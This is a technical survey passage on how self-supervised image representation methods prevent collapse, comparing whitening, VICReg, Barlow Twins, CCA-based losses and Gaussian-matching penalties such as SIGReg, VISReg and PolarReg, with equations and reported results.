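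A case with two channels shows what whitening does. Suppose the first has variance 4, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 2. The formula then gives, for channels with mean zero,

$$z_1 = \tfrac12 v_1, \qquad z_2 = v_2 - \tfrac12 v_1$$

The second output keeps only the part of the second channel that cannot be predicted from the first. If the second channel is almost a copy of the first, the subtraction leaves a tiny difference, which whitening scales up to variance one. If that difference is mostly noise, the two views of an image will differ in this output and the loss will be high. The network can lower the loss only by giving the second channel another feature that both views share.

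Complete collapse is impossible by construction. If the output is constant, $\Sigma$ is zero and has no inverse, so the calculation fails instead of returning a low loss.

Rescaling each channel separately is not enough. When Ermolov and colleagues replaced whitening with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, the loss reached zero after 50 epochs, but a linear classifier on the features scored only 68.2%, against about 92% for W-MSE after full training. Identical channels would explain the zero loss. If every channel has the same value, scaling to length one leaves only two possible embeddings, and the network only has to give both views of an image the same one.

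Whitening has three costs:

- **Batch size.** $\Sigma$ has an inverse only if the batch contains more images than the embedding has channels. Ermolov and colleagues use twice as many, so an embedding with 8,192 channels would need 16,384 images for each whitening step. Their own embeddings have 64 or 128 channels on the smaller datasets.
- **Noise.** The whitening matrix changes from batch to batch. To reduce the effect, they split each batch into random groups, whiten each group separately and average the losses. On two datasets they repeated this four times per step when using two views per image.
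- **Computation.** The work grows with the cube of the number of channels. At 128 channels, whitening took about 19 of the 478 milliseconds in a training step. At 8,192 channels, the cubic part would be about 262,000 times as large.

So whitening is cheap for narrow embeddings and impractical at the widths where Barlow Twins works best.

With four views per image, W-MSE reached 69.4% on ImageNet after 100 epochs, ahead of SimSiam's 68.1%, and 72.6% after 400 epochs, slightly behind BYOL's 73.2%. It scored 0.2 to 2.8 points below both SimCLR and BYOL on all four smaller datasets when it used two views, as the other methods do. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra views, which W-MSE can use efficiently because it compares every pair of them without needing negatives.

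Uncorrelated channels are not useful in themselves either. Ermolov and colleagues also whitened the embeddings of a contrastive method, which is already protected against collapse. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.5% to 77.4% with unscaled embeddings, and training diverged when they scaled the whitened embeddings to length one.

### VICReg's three terms

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, return to a penalty but split it into separate parts for variance and correlation. The name stands for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation. For a batch of embeddings $Z$ with $d$ channels, the two penalties are

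$$v(Z) = \frac1d \sum_j \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\Big), \qquad c(Z) = \frac1d \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)^2$$

The variance term $v$ is a *hinge*, which means that it penalises a channel whose standard deviation is below 1 and ignores it otherwise. The constant $\epsilon$, 0.0001, prevents division by zero in the gradient. The covariance term $c$ penalises correlated channels, much as in Barlow Twins. With the invariance term $s$, the mean squared distance between positive pairs, the full loss is

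$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, s(Z, Z') + \mu\,[v(Z) + v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z) + c(Z')]$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ contain the embeddings of the two views. The default weights are $\lambda = \mu = 25$ and $\nu = 1$. Bardes and colleagues tested other weights on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs.

| Invariance $\lambda$ | Variance $\mu$ | Covariance $\nu$ | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | collapse |
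| 25 | 0 | 1 | collapse |
| 0 | 25 | 1 | collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | collapse |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | collapse |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 68.3% |

The covariance term can't prevent complete collapse, because the covariances of a constant output are all zero. The variance term can, but it allows all channels to be identical. VICReg reached 57.5% with the variance term but no covariance term, almost the same as the 57.3% that Barlow Twins reached without its redundancy term. The variance term's hinge and Barlow Twins' division by the standard deviation therefore seem to protect about equally well against collapse.

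The collapse at equal weights shows that using all three terms is not enough to prevent it. A simple case suggests why. If all 8,192 channels are identical with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for each view the variance term is $1 - \sigma$ and the covariance term is $8{,}191\,\sigma^4$. The network could lower the covariance term by making the channels different, but it can also shrink them. If it only shrinks them, the weighted sum of the two terms is lowest at $\sigma \approx 0.03$ for equal weights, and at about 0.09 when the variance weight is 25 times the covariance weight. A strong covariance penalty early in training, when channels are still very similar, can therefore push the embeddings towards a constant. Bardes and colleagues found stable training when the invariance and variance weights were equal and both larger than the covariance weight.

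VICReg, like Barlow Twins, benefits from a wide projector. Accuracy after 100 epochs rose from 55.9% with 256 channels to 65.1% with 2,048 and 68.6% with 8,192, then levelled off at 68.8% with 16,384. Bardes and colleagues argue that a wide nonlinear projector lets the covariance term reduce other dependencies between encoder features besides correlation. For example, two features that always have the same size but unrelated signs are uncorrelated, so a covariance penalty on the features themselves would not affect them. If the projector squares each feature, the two squares are identical, and the penalty applies. Batch size matters less. Accuracy was 67.3% with batches of 128 images and 68.6% with batches of 2,048.

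After 1,000 epochs VICReg reached 73.2% accuracy, the same as Barlow Twins. VICReg's main advantage is that it computes the two penalties separately for each branch, so the branches can be different networks that process different kinds of data. When the two branches did not share weights, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for VICReg and by 4.5 for Barlow Twins. In a test that matched photographs with captions, VICReg ranked the right caption first for 33.6% of images, compared with 31.4% for Barlow Twins.

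The penalties can also replace the predictor in an asymmetric method. Without either a predictor or batch normalisation in its heads, SimSiam collapsed. With the variance term it reached 56.8% accuracy, and with both penalties 66.1%. When Bardes and colleagues added the variance term to SimSiam with a predictor but no batch normalisation in its heads, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 67.3%. Adding a predictor to VICReg changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

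A floor on the variance can conflict with other parts of the loss. In *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning*, Nguyen-Lam, Pham and colleagues (2026) train a small network on frozen features with a loss that pulls all examples of a class towards one point. This reduces the variance within each class, while the hinge pushes variance up. They use a correlation penalty instead, because it does not depend on the size of the variance.

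### Variance or standard deviation in the hinge

VICReg applies its hinge to each channel's standard deviation rather than its variance. Bardes and colleagues call this choice crucial, even though one is below 1 exactly when the other is. They argue that with the variance, the gradient vanishes as the embeddings shrink, so the hinge has little effect when it is most needed.

They did not test this claim, but Dizayee (2026) did in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each version of the hinge, varying the hinge's weight $\mu$ from 0.001 to 100. He set the invariance weight to 1 and the covariance weight to 100, and ran each setting three times. The table shows linear-probe accuracy.

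| Weight $\mu$ | Hinge on the variance | Hinge on the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | not run | collapse |
| 0.01 | not run | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | collapse | 82.9% |
| 0.35 | collapse | not run |
| 0.4 | 84.8% | not run |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| 1 (default) | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 87.7% |

The two versions are equally good at the default weight. But the variance version collapses when the weight falls below a threshold between 0.35 and 0.4, while the threshold for the other version is between 0.003 and 0.01. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4 for the variance version and 0.003 to 0.01 for the other.

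The gradients explain the gap. For a value $z$ in a channel with average $\bar z$, each hinge pushes $z$ away from the average with a strength proportional to

$$2(z - \bar z) \;\;\text{(variance)}, \qquad \frac{z - \bar z}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon}} \;\;\text{(standard deviation)}$$

The invariance term pulls the two views together with a strength proportional to their distance. If all embeddings shrink by half, this pull halves, and so does the push of the variance hinge. Their ratio stays the same, so the weight $\mu$ alone decides which is stronger. The push of the standard-deviation hinge stays about the same, because its numerator and denominator shrink together. It therefore grows relative to the pull as the embeddings shrink, until the standard deviation falls below $\sqrt\epsilon = 0.01$. Below that, it acts like a variance hinge with a push 50 times as strong.

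The one-weight example predicts the thresholds. Near $w = 0$, and ignoring the covariance term and weight decay, the weight grows if

$$\mu > \frac{s}{1+s} \;\;\text{(variance)}, \qquad \mu > 2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\frac{s}{1+s} \;\;\text{(standard deviation)}$$

With a view noise of $s = 0.6$, the variance threshold is 0.375, which matches the experiment. The same $s$ puts the other threshold at 0.0075, inside the measured range of 0.003 to 0.01. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.01 should move that threshold to 0.075. Dizayee tested this $\epsilon$ in single runs, and the network collapsed at a weight of 0.05 but not at 0.1.

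A hinge on the variance can work, contrary to what Bardes and colleagues suggest, but it leaves much less room for error. VICReg's weights correspond to $\mu = 0.5$ on Dizayee's scale, not far above the variance threshold. When he also used VICReg's covariance weight, the standard-deviation version scored 89.2% and the variance version 88.6%. The thresholds probably differ for other networks and datasets, since he tested only one small network on small photographs.

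A healthy run close to a threshold can look collapsed for a long time. At a weight of 0.01, the runs with the standard-deviation hinge were indistinguishable from collapsing ones until about epoch 50. Stopping them early would have made the threshold seem higher than it is.

### Reading the losses as information

Zbontar and colleagues connect their loss to the *information bottleneck*, a principle from information theory. Applied here, it requires an embedding $Z$ to contain as much information as possible about the image $X$ and as little as possible about the alteration. In terms of entropy $H$, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is, this means minimising

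$$H(Z \mid X) - \lambda' H(Z)$$

where $\lambda'$ is a positive weight. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the embedding varies between views of one image, and $H(Z)$ how much it varies overall. Estimating the entropy of thousands of channels would take far more data than one batch, so Zbontar and colleagues simplify:

1. They assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. The entropy then depends only on the determinant of the covariance matrix.
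2. Maximising this determinant directly did not give the best accuracy. They minimise the squared correlations between channels instead, which has the same optimum if every channel has variance one.
3. They compute the correlations between the two views and not within one view, which made little difference in practice.

The Barlow Twins paper uses its Gaussian assumption to explain why the method works with smaller batches than SimCLR. It interprets the contrastive loss as an estimate of entropy that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, and such estimates need many samples in high dimensions. Assuming a Gaussian distribution reduces the problem to estimating correlations.

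The loss measures entropy correctly only if the Gaussian assumption holds. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the formula gives an upper limit. Decorrelating the channels raises this limit, but the actual entropy can stay well below it.

Another difficulty is that many such readings treat the network's output as random, but in an ordinary network the input fully determines it. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, derive the necessary quantities for networks without randomness. They then relate VICReg's loss to mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and state the assumptions this requires. They also derive a bound on how well the features will work on later tasks.

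*On the Optimal Representation Efficiency of Barlow Twins* (Zhang, 2025) makes the stronger claim that Barlow Twins uses all dimensions of the embedding equally if the cross-correlation matrix equals the identity. But the proof shows that the matrix can equal the identity only if the alterations add no noise. Likewise, in the one-weight example, the correlation $1/(1+s)$ reaches 1 only for $s = 0$. The theorem therefore describes a limit that real training can't reach, and it doesn't show how close a trained network comes.

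### Why decorrelation does not guarantee full rank

*Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells, 2023) compares these losses with *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. CCA takes two sets of measurements of the same objects and finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. In self-supervised learning, the two sets are the two views of an image.

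For linear networks, Chapman and colleagues prove that the best solutions of VICReg's loss find the same directions as CCA. But the embedding's rank may be lower than its number of channels. Suppose two views share two features, one with a correlation of 0.9 between the views and the other with 0.5, and the embedding has two channels, each with variance one. The table compares the losses at the default weights, averaging VICReg's invariance term over channels as its published code does.

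| Embedding | VICReg | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|
| One channel for each feature | 15 | 0.26 |
| Both channels copy the better feature | 7 | 0.03 |

Both losses are lower when the embedding copies the better feature than when it includes the weaker one, because the views disagree too often about the weaker feature. Wider embeddings increase the penalty for copies and so favour including weaker features, but the result of Chapman and colleagues still doesn't guarantee full rank. The analysis is harder for Barlow Twins, where they support the same conclusion with both mathematical and experimental arguments.

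A lower rank hurts only if a later task needs the missing directions, which are the ones where the views have least in common.

The weights of the loss influence which features the network keeps, and there is no general rule for choosing them. Chapman and colleagues propose a loss without any weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathrm{tr}\, C + \lVert V \rVert_F^2$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the covariances between the two views in both orders, $V$ is the sum of the covariance matrices within each view, and $\lVert V \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $V$. For a single channel with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between views, the loss is $-4\rho\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^4$. A constant output has a loss of 0. If the views are positively correlated, increasing the channel's variance from zero lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum of $-\rho^2$ at $\sigma^2 = \rho/2$. On CIFAR-10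 and CIFAR-100, this loss performed about as well as Barlow Twins and VICReg.

The comparison with CCA is weaker for real, nonlinear networks. Karakasis and Saad explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) that a flexible enough network can make its outputs for two sets of measurements correlate strongly even if the measurements have little in common. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the network has found something the measurements share.

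### Dependence that correlations miss

Two channels can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose the first channel follows a standard normal distribution, and the second is a copy of it with the sign flipped at random. The correlation is zero and both variances are one, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms are both at their minimum. But the two values always have the same magnitude, so a plot of one channel against the other forms an X.

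Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Radial-VCReg*, using an X-shaped cloud of points. Gradient descent on the variance and covariance terms left the cloud unchanged. When they added a term that compares the lengths of the embeddings with those expected from a Gaussian distribution, the points spread into a round cloud within 200,000 steps. The extra term is not a complete solution, since a distribution can have the right lengths and variances without being Gaussian.

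In real training the benefit was small. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the extra term raised VICReg's accuracy from 64.2% to 66.0% with 512 channels, but only from 68.0% to 68.3% with 2,048. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it added 1.5 points with 512 channels and gave no gain with 8,192. This fits Bardes and colleagues' argument that a wide nonlinear projector already exposes many hidden dependencies to the covariance term.

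Some dependencies involve three or more channels at once. If two channels take the values 1 and −1 at random and a third is their product, every pair is uncorrelated, yet any two channels determine the third. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) extends Barlow Twins to such redundancies, which don't show up in pairwise correlations. LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg, instead constrains the whole distribution of the embeddings.

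## Requiring embeddings to follow a Gaussian distribution

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed in November 2025, pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in every direction. Papers from 2026 dispute whether its penalty, SIGReg, achieves this in practice and whether an isotropic Gaussian is the right target.

### The argument for an isotropic Gaussian

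Balestriero and LeCun assume that nobody knows during training which tasks the features will later be used for, so they look for the distribution that keeps the error small on the worst possible task.

Take an embedding with two directions. In one version both directions have variance 1, and in another the variances are 1.8 and 0.2. The two versions contain the same information and have the same total variance. A linear probe often includes a penalty on large coefficients, and this penalty shrinks the coefficient for a direction with variance $\lambda_k$ by the fraction

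$$\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_k + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows this fraction for $\kappa = 0.1$.

| The task depends on | Variances 1 and 1 | Variances 1.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| the first direction | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| the second direction | 9.1% | 33.3% |

The uneven embedding does better on one task and much worse on the other. Balestriero and LeCun prove that every uneven embedding does worse on a task that depends only on the direction with the smallest variance.

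They also prove that uneven variances make the coefficients noisier when the probe has no penalty. The total noise is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, which is 2 for the even embedding and 5.6 for the uneven one. This noise matters less for predictions, because the noisy coefficient multiplies a direction with small values. An unpenalised least-squares probe makes the same predictions however the directions are scaled, as long as none of them has shrunk to zero.

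These results call for equal variances but not for a Gaussian shape. The shape comes from an analysis of probes that average the labels of all embeddings within a fixed radius of a new one. If the embeddings are denser on one side, more neighbours come from that side and the average leans towards their labels. The resulting error depends on how steeply the density $p$ changes, which the Fisher information measures:

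$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log p(z) \rVert^2$$

Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest $J$, which is again $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all variances are equal.

The theorem assumes that the labels vary equally fast in every direction on average, which formalizes not knowing the task. It also applies only to neighbourhoods of small radius. In 256 dimensions, two independent samples from the target distribution lie about 23 units apart, so such a neighbourhood contains hardly any other images.

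Another gap between the theory and the method is that the theorems concern the features a probe uses, while LeJEPA's penalty acts on the projector's output.

### How SIGReg compares a batch with a Gaussian

Comparing two distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions would take far more images than a batch contains. SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation) instead relies on the fact that, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are identical. Projecting an embedding $z$ onto a unit vector $a$ gives a number, $a \cdot z$. If the embeddings follow the target distribution, these numbers follow a standard normal distribution for every $a$.

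The X-shaped cloud that satisfied VICReg's variance and covariance terms shows why this helps. Its points look normally distributed along either axis, but half of them land exactly on zero along a diagonal.

For a batch of $N$ embeddings, SIGReg works as follows:

1. Draw random unit vectors, called *slices*. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 and draw new ones at every training step.
2. Project all embeddings onto each slice, which gives $N$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ per slice.
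3. For 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5, compute the average of $e^{itx_j}$ over the batch. This average, $\hat\varphi(t)$, is the *empirical characteristic function*. Its real part is the average of $\cos(tx_j)$ and its imaginary part the average of $\sin(tx_j)$.
4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley statistic:
$$T = N \int e^{-t^2/2}\,\big|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,dt$$
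5. Average $T$ over all slices.

With this formula, batches of 256 samples drawn from a Gaussian have an average $T$ of about 1.06, while a batch in which every embedding is zero has a $T$ of about 105. A constant output therefore no longer minimises the loss.

Balestriero and LeCun considered other statistical tests. Some compare moments, such as the variance or skewness, but many distributions share any finite list of moments, and the gradients of high moments can become very large. Tests that sort the samples are awkward to run across many GPUs. The Epps–Pulley statistic has bounded gradients, and the computation it needs grows only linearly with the batch size and the embedding dimension.

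One test of this method used points in 512 dimensions that followed a Gaussian except in the first two, where they formed an X. Gradient descent with only 16 new slices per step turned the X into a round cloud. Drawing 16 new slices at each step can work better than reusing thousands of fixed ones.

### The full loss and its results

LeJEPA uses several views of each image, typically two large crops and six small ones. Its loss for a batch is

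$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert z_v - \bar z \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \text{SIGReg}(Z_v)$$

where $V$ is the number of views, $z_v$ is the embedding of one view, $\bar z$ is the average embedding of the image's large crops, and $Z_v$ contains the embeddings of view $v$ for all images in the batch. The first term is the invariance term, averaged over images. The recommended weight $\lambda$ is 0.05. There is no stop-gradient, predictor or teacher, so the gradient also flows through $\bar z$.

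VICReg is close to the special case of this penalty in which the statistic $T$ compares only the mean and standard deviation of each projection with those of a standard normal. With many slices, the penalty then forces the embeddings to have mean zero and uncorrelated channels of variance one.

In the main result, ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, reached 79% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-L, a transformer with about half as many weights, reached 77.1%, and a large convolutional network reached 78.5%. Batch size had little effect on accuracy. In a 100-epoch test, ViT-L reached 72.2% with 128 images per batch and between 74.1% and 74.7% with 256 to 1,024. Balestriero and LeCun also trained about 50 networks of eight types on a ten-class subset of ImageNet without changing the method, and all reached between 91.5% and 95%. A moving-average teacher made vision transformers slightly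 more accurate, but removing it did not cause collapse.

LeJEPA performs about as well as I-JEPA on other datasets. The table shows the average accuracy over eight datasets for frozen features trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Weights | Epochs | One label per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 304 million | 100 | 29.6% | 79.5% |
| I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 30.2% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA, improved version | 632 million | 300 | 32.1% | 80.7% |

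LeJEPA reached this result with a smaller network and a third of the epochs. The rank correlation between its training loss and probe accuracy was about 0.85, and almost 0.99 after a correction for $\lambda$, so researchers can use the loss to choose between runs without labels.

### When the embeddings shrink

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, computed the size of SIGReg's gradient as they scaled the embeddings down step by step. The gradient vanished as the embeddings approached zero, so the penalty does least to counter collapse when collapse is nearly complete.

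The formula for $T$ shows why. If all projections on a slice are close to zero, $\hat\varphi(t)$ is close to 1, and the gradient for one projection $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_j} \approx -2\int e^{-t^2/2}\,\big(1 - e^{-t^2/2}\big)\,t\,\sin(t x_j)\,dt \;\approx\; -3.2\,x_j$$

Gradient descent pushes $x_j$ away from zero, but the push is proportional to $x_j$, so it weakens as the embeddings shrink and vanishes at zero. A network that outputs zero for every image would therefore keep doing so.

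As with VICReg's hinge on the variance, the pull of the invariance term shrinks in proportion too, so the outcome depends on which term is stronger. In the one-weight example, with a view noise of $s = 0.25$, two views per image and a batch of 256, the weight grows from near zero whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0002. LeJEPA's default of 0.05 is about 200 times that. Complete collapse is therefore unstable in this example, although the fading gradient would make a nearly collapsed network recover more slowly than a constant one would.

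VISReg separates the size of the embeddings from the shape of their distribution. It keeps LeJEPA's invariance term and adds three penalties:

- **Scale.** For each channel, the penalty is $(1-\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the channel's standard deviation over the batch. Its push does not fade as the channel shrinks, for the same reason as with VICReg's hinge on the standard deviation.
- **Shape.** The embeddings are first centred and divided by their standard deviations, so only their shape remains. For each random slice, the method sorts the projections and compares them with the values expected from a normal distribution, a measure called the sliced Wasserstein distance.
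- **Centre.** The penalty is the squared length of the average embedding.

For three images, the expected sorted values are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. If the projections are −0.5, −0.4 and 0.9, the shape penalty for this slice is the average squared difference, about 0.08.

VISReg applies a stop-gradient to the standard deviations in its shape penalty to keep the penalty from changing the scale. This stop-gradient does not prevent collapse. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on three datasets.

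Wu and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out one penalty at a time. Accuracy was 91.8% with all three penalties, 91.4% without the centre penalty, 33.4% without the shape penalty and 20.8% without the scale penalty. The scale penalty alone does not stop the channels from repeating each other. Without the scale penalty, nothing in the loss controls the size of the embeddings.

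The fading gradient does not seem to lower LeJEPA's accuracy much on the full ImageNet. VISReg and LeJEPA both reached 75.6% with ViT-L/14 after 100 epochs. VISReg's clearer advantages are that it uses less memory and needs fewer slices. In a simulation with 50,000 images per batch, it used 13.7% as much memory as SIGReg. On a single GPU, cutting the slices from 1,024 to 128 lowered accuracy by 13.9 points for SIGReg and by 2.4 points for VISReg. Spreading the slices over eight GPUs closed this gap for both methods.

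### Batches that pass with missing dimensions

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, examined dimensional collapse instead. They drew 1,000 batches of 256 samples from a 64-dimensional Gaussian and computed SIGReg for each. A batch passed their test if its SIGReg value was at or below about the 95th percentile of these reference values.

They then confined batches to a random lower-dimensional subspace and minimized SIGReg within it by gradient descent. All rank-48 batches passed, with lower values than every true Gaussian batch. Even at rank 32, with half of the dimensions missing, 90% passed.

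A random slice runs partly along every direction of the space, so it averages over filled and empty dimensions. Suppose a Gaussian of rank 48 has the same total variance as the target. It has a variance of 1.33 in 48 directions and zero in 16, and the variance of its projections on a random slice is 1 on average. The slices differ only slightly from one another, and the variance of this quantity across slices is

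$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)} = \frac{2 \times 16}{48 \times 66} = 0.0101$$

for $d = 64$ dimensions and rank $r = 48$. Sampling has a similar effect. If researchers estimate the variance of a standard normal from $N$ samples, the estimate itself has a variance of about $2/N$.

| Batch size | Effect of the missing dimensions | Effect of sampling, $2/N$ | Ratio | Batches of rank 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
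| 256 | 0.0101 | 0.0078 | 1.3 | pass |
| 1,024 | 0.0101 | 0.0020 | 5.2 | fail |

Neither formula includes the number of slices, and in the experiments only larger batches helped, not more slices. The ratio gives only a rough threshold. For rank 32 and a batch of 256 it is 3.9, yet most batches still passed.

The problem grows with the embedding dimension. If three quarters of the dimensions are filled, the effect of the unfilled ones falls from 0.0101 in 64 dimensions to 0.0026 in 256.

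SIGReg still exerts some pressure towards full rank despite this result. In the experiment, gradient descent could adjust every embedding in a single batch, whereas an encoder has to embed new images at every step. By Das and Chaudhari's formula, the expected SIGReg of a random rank-48 Gaussian batch is about 29% higher than that of a full-rank batch of 256. Averaged over many batches, this difference weakly pushes the network towards using more dimensions.

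Their measurements during training are consistent with SIGReg pushing the embeddings only weakly toward an isotropic distribution. They trained an encoder with SIGReg on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes, and computed the participation ratio of its 64-dimensional embeddings. The ratio rose from 22.6 after 40 epochs to 40.0 after 200, still below the 64 of an isotropic distribution. The invariance term may also contribute to this gap, because it shrinks the embeddings along directions in which views disagree, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

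### Separating length from direction

The length of an embedding can reveal departures from a Gaussian that variances and correlations miss. In high dimensions, samples from an isotropic Gaussian almost all have a length close to $\sqrt d$, and their lengths follow a known distribution, the chi distribution. Radial-VCReg, the method Kuang and colleagues tested on the X-shaped cloud, adds a penalty on the lengths to VICReg's terms:

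$$\frac{\beta_1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\tfrac12 \lVert z_i\rVert^2 - (d-1)\log\lVert z_i\rVert\Big) - \beta_2\,\hat H$$

The first part is smallest when every length equals $\sqrt{d-1}$. The second part, $\hat H$, estimates the entropy of the lengths from the gaps between neighbouring sorted values and keeps the lengths from all becoming equal. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, the penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the actual lengths and the chi distribution, up to a constant.

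Kuang and colleagues prove that correcting both the lengths and the covariance makes more distributions Gaussian than correcting the covariance alone, but not all of them. Suppose every embedding lies along one of the 64 coordinate axes, chosen at random with a random sign, and the lengths follow the chi distribution. All variances are one, all correlations are zero and the lengths are correct, but the embeddings are not Gaussian because 63 of the 64 channels are zero for every image.

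To rule this out, the directions need a constraint too. A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when the lengths follow the chi distribution, the directions are spread evenly over the sphere, and length and direction are independent. Das and Chaudhari turned these conditions into separate penalties. One sorts the lengths in a batch and compares them with the expected sorted values. Another computes the inner product between the directions of every pair of images, sorts the results and compares them with what evenly spread directions would give.

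The direction penalty detects missing dimensions far more reliably than SIGReg. With 64 evenly filled dimensions and 256 images, the average squared inner product is $1/64$, or 0.0156, and varies between batches by about 0.0001. If the embeddings fill only 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170 however they are arranged, which is about 11 standard deviations higher.

### The invariance term ties length to direction

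Das and Chaudhari argue that the third condition, independence, is undesirable because the invariance term works against it. If all views of image $i$ have embeddings of the same length $\rho_i$, the invariance term is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2\, D_i$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Suppose a batch contains a clear photograph of a dog with $D = 0.2$ and an ambiguous photograph with $D = 0.8$, and the two embeddings have lengths 7 and 9. If the ambiguous photograph has the longer embedding, the sum is $49 \times 0.2 + 81 \times 0.8 = 74.6$. If the lengths are exchanged, it is $81 \times 0.2 + 49 \times 0.8 = 55.4$. The set of lengths is the same in both cases, so a penalty on the lengths alone does not care which image has which. The invariance term therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous images.

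Embeddings of ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, so their directions differ systematically from those of clear images. Length then depends on direction, which an isotropic Gaussian does not allow. In trained encoders, including those trained with SIGReg, Das and Chaudhari found that embeddings were shorter the further their directions were from the average direction of their class. The assumption that views share a length also held well enough, changing the invariance term by less than 5% for 91% of images in one of their encoders.

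This effect is limited. In 256 dimensions, lengths that follow the chi distribution average about 16 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the weight $\rho_i^2$ of most images in the sum is within 20% of the average.

To test their argument, Das and Chaudhari trained a vision transformer for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without a penalty for dependence. Their final method, PolarReg, drops this penalty. At each step, it also computes a target with a better length and direction for every embedding and pulls the embedding toward it, using a stop-gradient to hold the target fixed. This makes the strength of the pull independent of the batch size and the embedding dimension.

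| Penalty | Linear probe | Dependence of length on direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction | 81.0% | 114.7 |
| PolarReg | 82.4% | not given |

The second row came closest to independence and did better than SIGReg, but dropping the independence penalty added another point. The 2.1-point lead of the plain length and direction penalties over SIGReg may partly reflect tuning. SIGReg ran at its recommended weight of $\lambda = 0.05$, and Das and Chaudhari note that LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points with $\lambda$.

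On the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 77.2% with ViT-L/14 after 100 epochs, compared with 75.6% for both LeJEPA and VISReg. After 400 epochs it reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg. With the smaller ViT-B/16, PolarReg reached 76.7%, below the 78.2% that DINO had already reached with that network after 400 epochs.

Letting an embedding's length depend on its direction is also useful because the length then indicates how ambiguous the image is. On ImageNet's validation set, the linear probe correctly classified 76.7% of all images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

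### Are isotropic embeddings desirable?

Balestriero and LeCun argue for equal variances by considering the worst possible task. Das and Chaudhari object that real tasks have structure. In the two-direction example, the uneven embedding works better for a task that depends on the direction with variance 1.8, because the probe's penalty shrinks its coefficient by 5.3%, compared with 9.1% when the variances are equal. If later tasks usually depend on the directions in which images vary most, guarding against the worst case lowers accuracy on the tasks people have.

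This is a sound objection to the theorem, but the PolarReg experiments do not test it. Despite the paper's title, PolarReg's target is almost isotropic, in the sense that the variances are nearly equal in all directions. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions have the right distributions, the average squared value along any direction stays within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, even if length depends on direction. In 256 dimensions it lies between 0.88 and 1.12. The embeddings trained with length and direction penalties also had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 out of 64 on Tiny-ImageNet, higher than SIGReg's. The experiments therefore support spreading the embeddings more evenly than SIGReg does, and they are evidence against also requiring length and direction to be independent.

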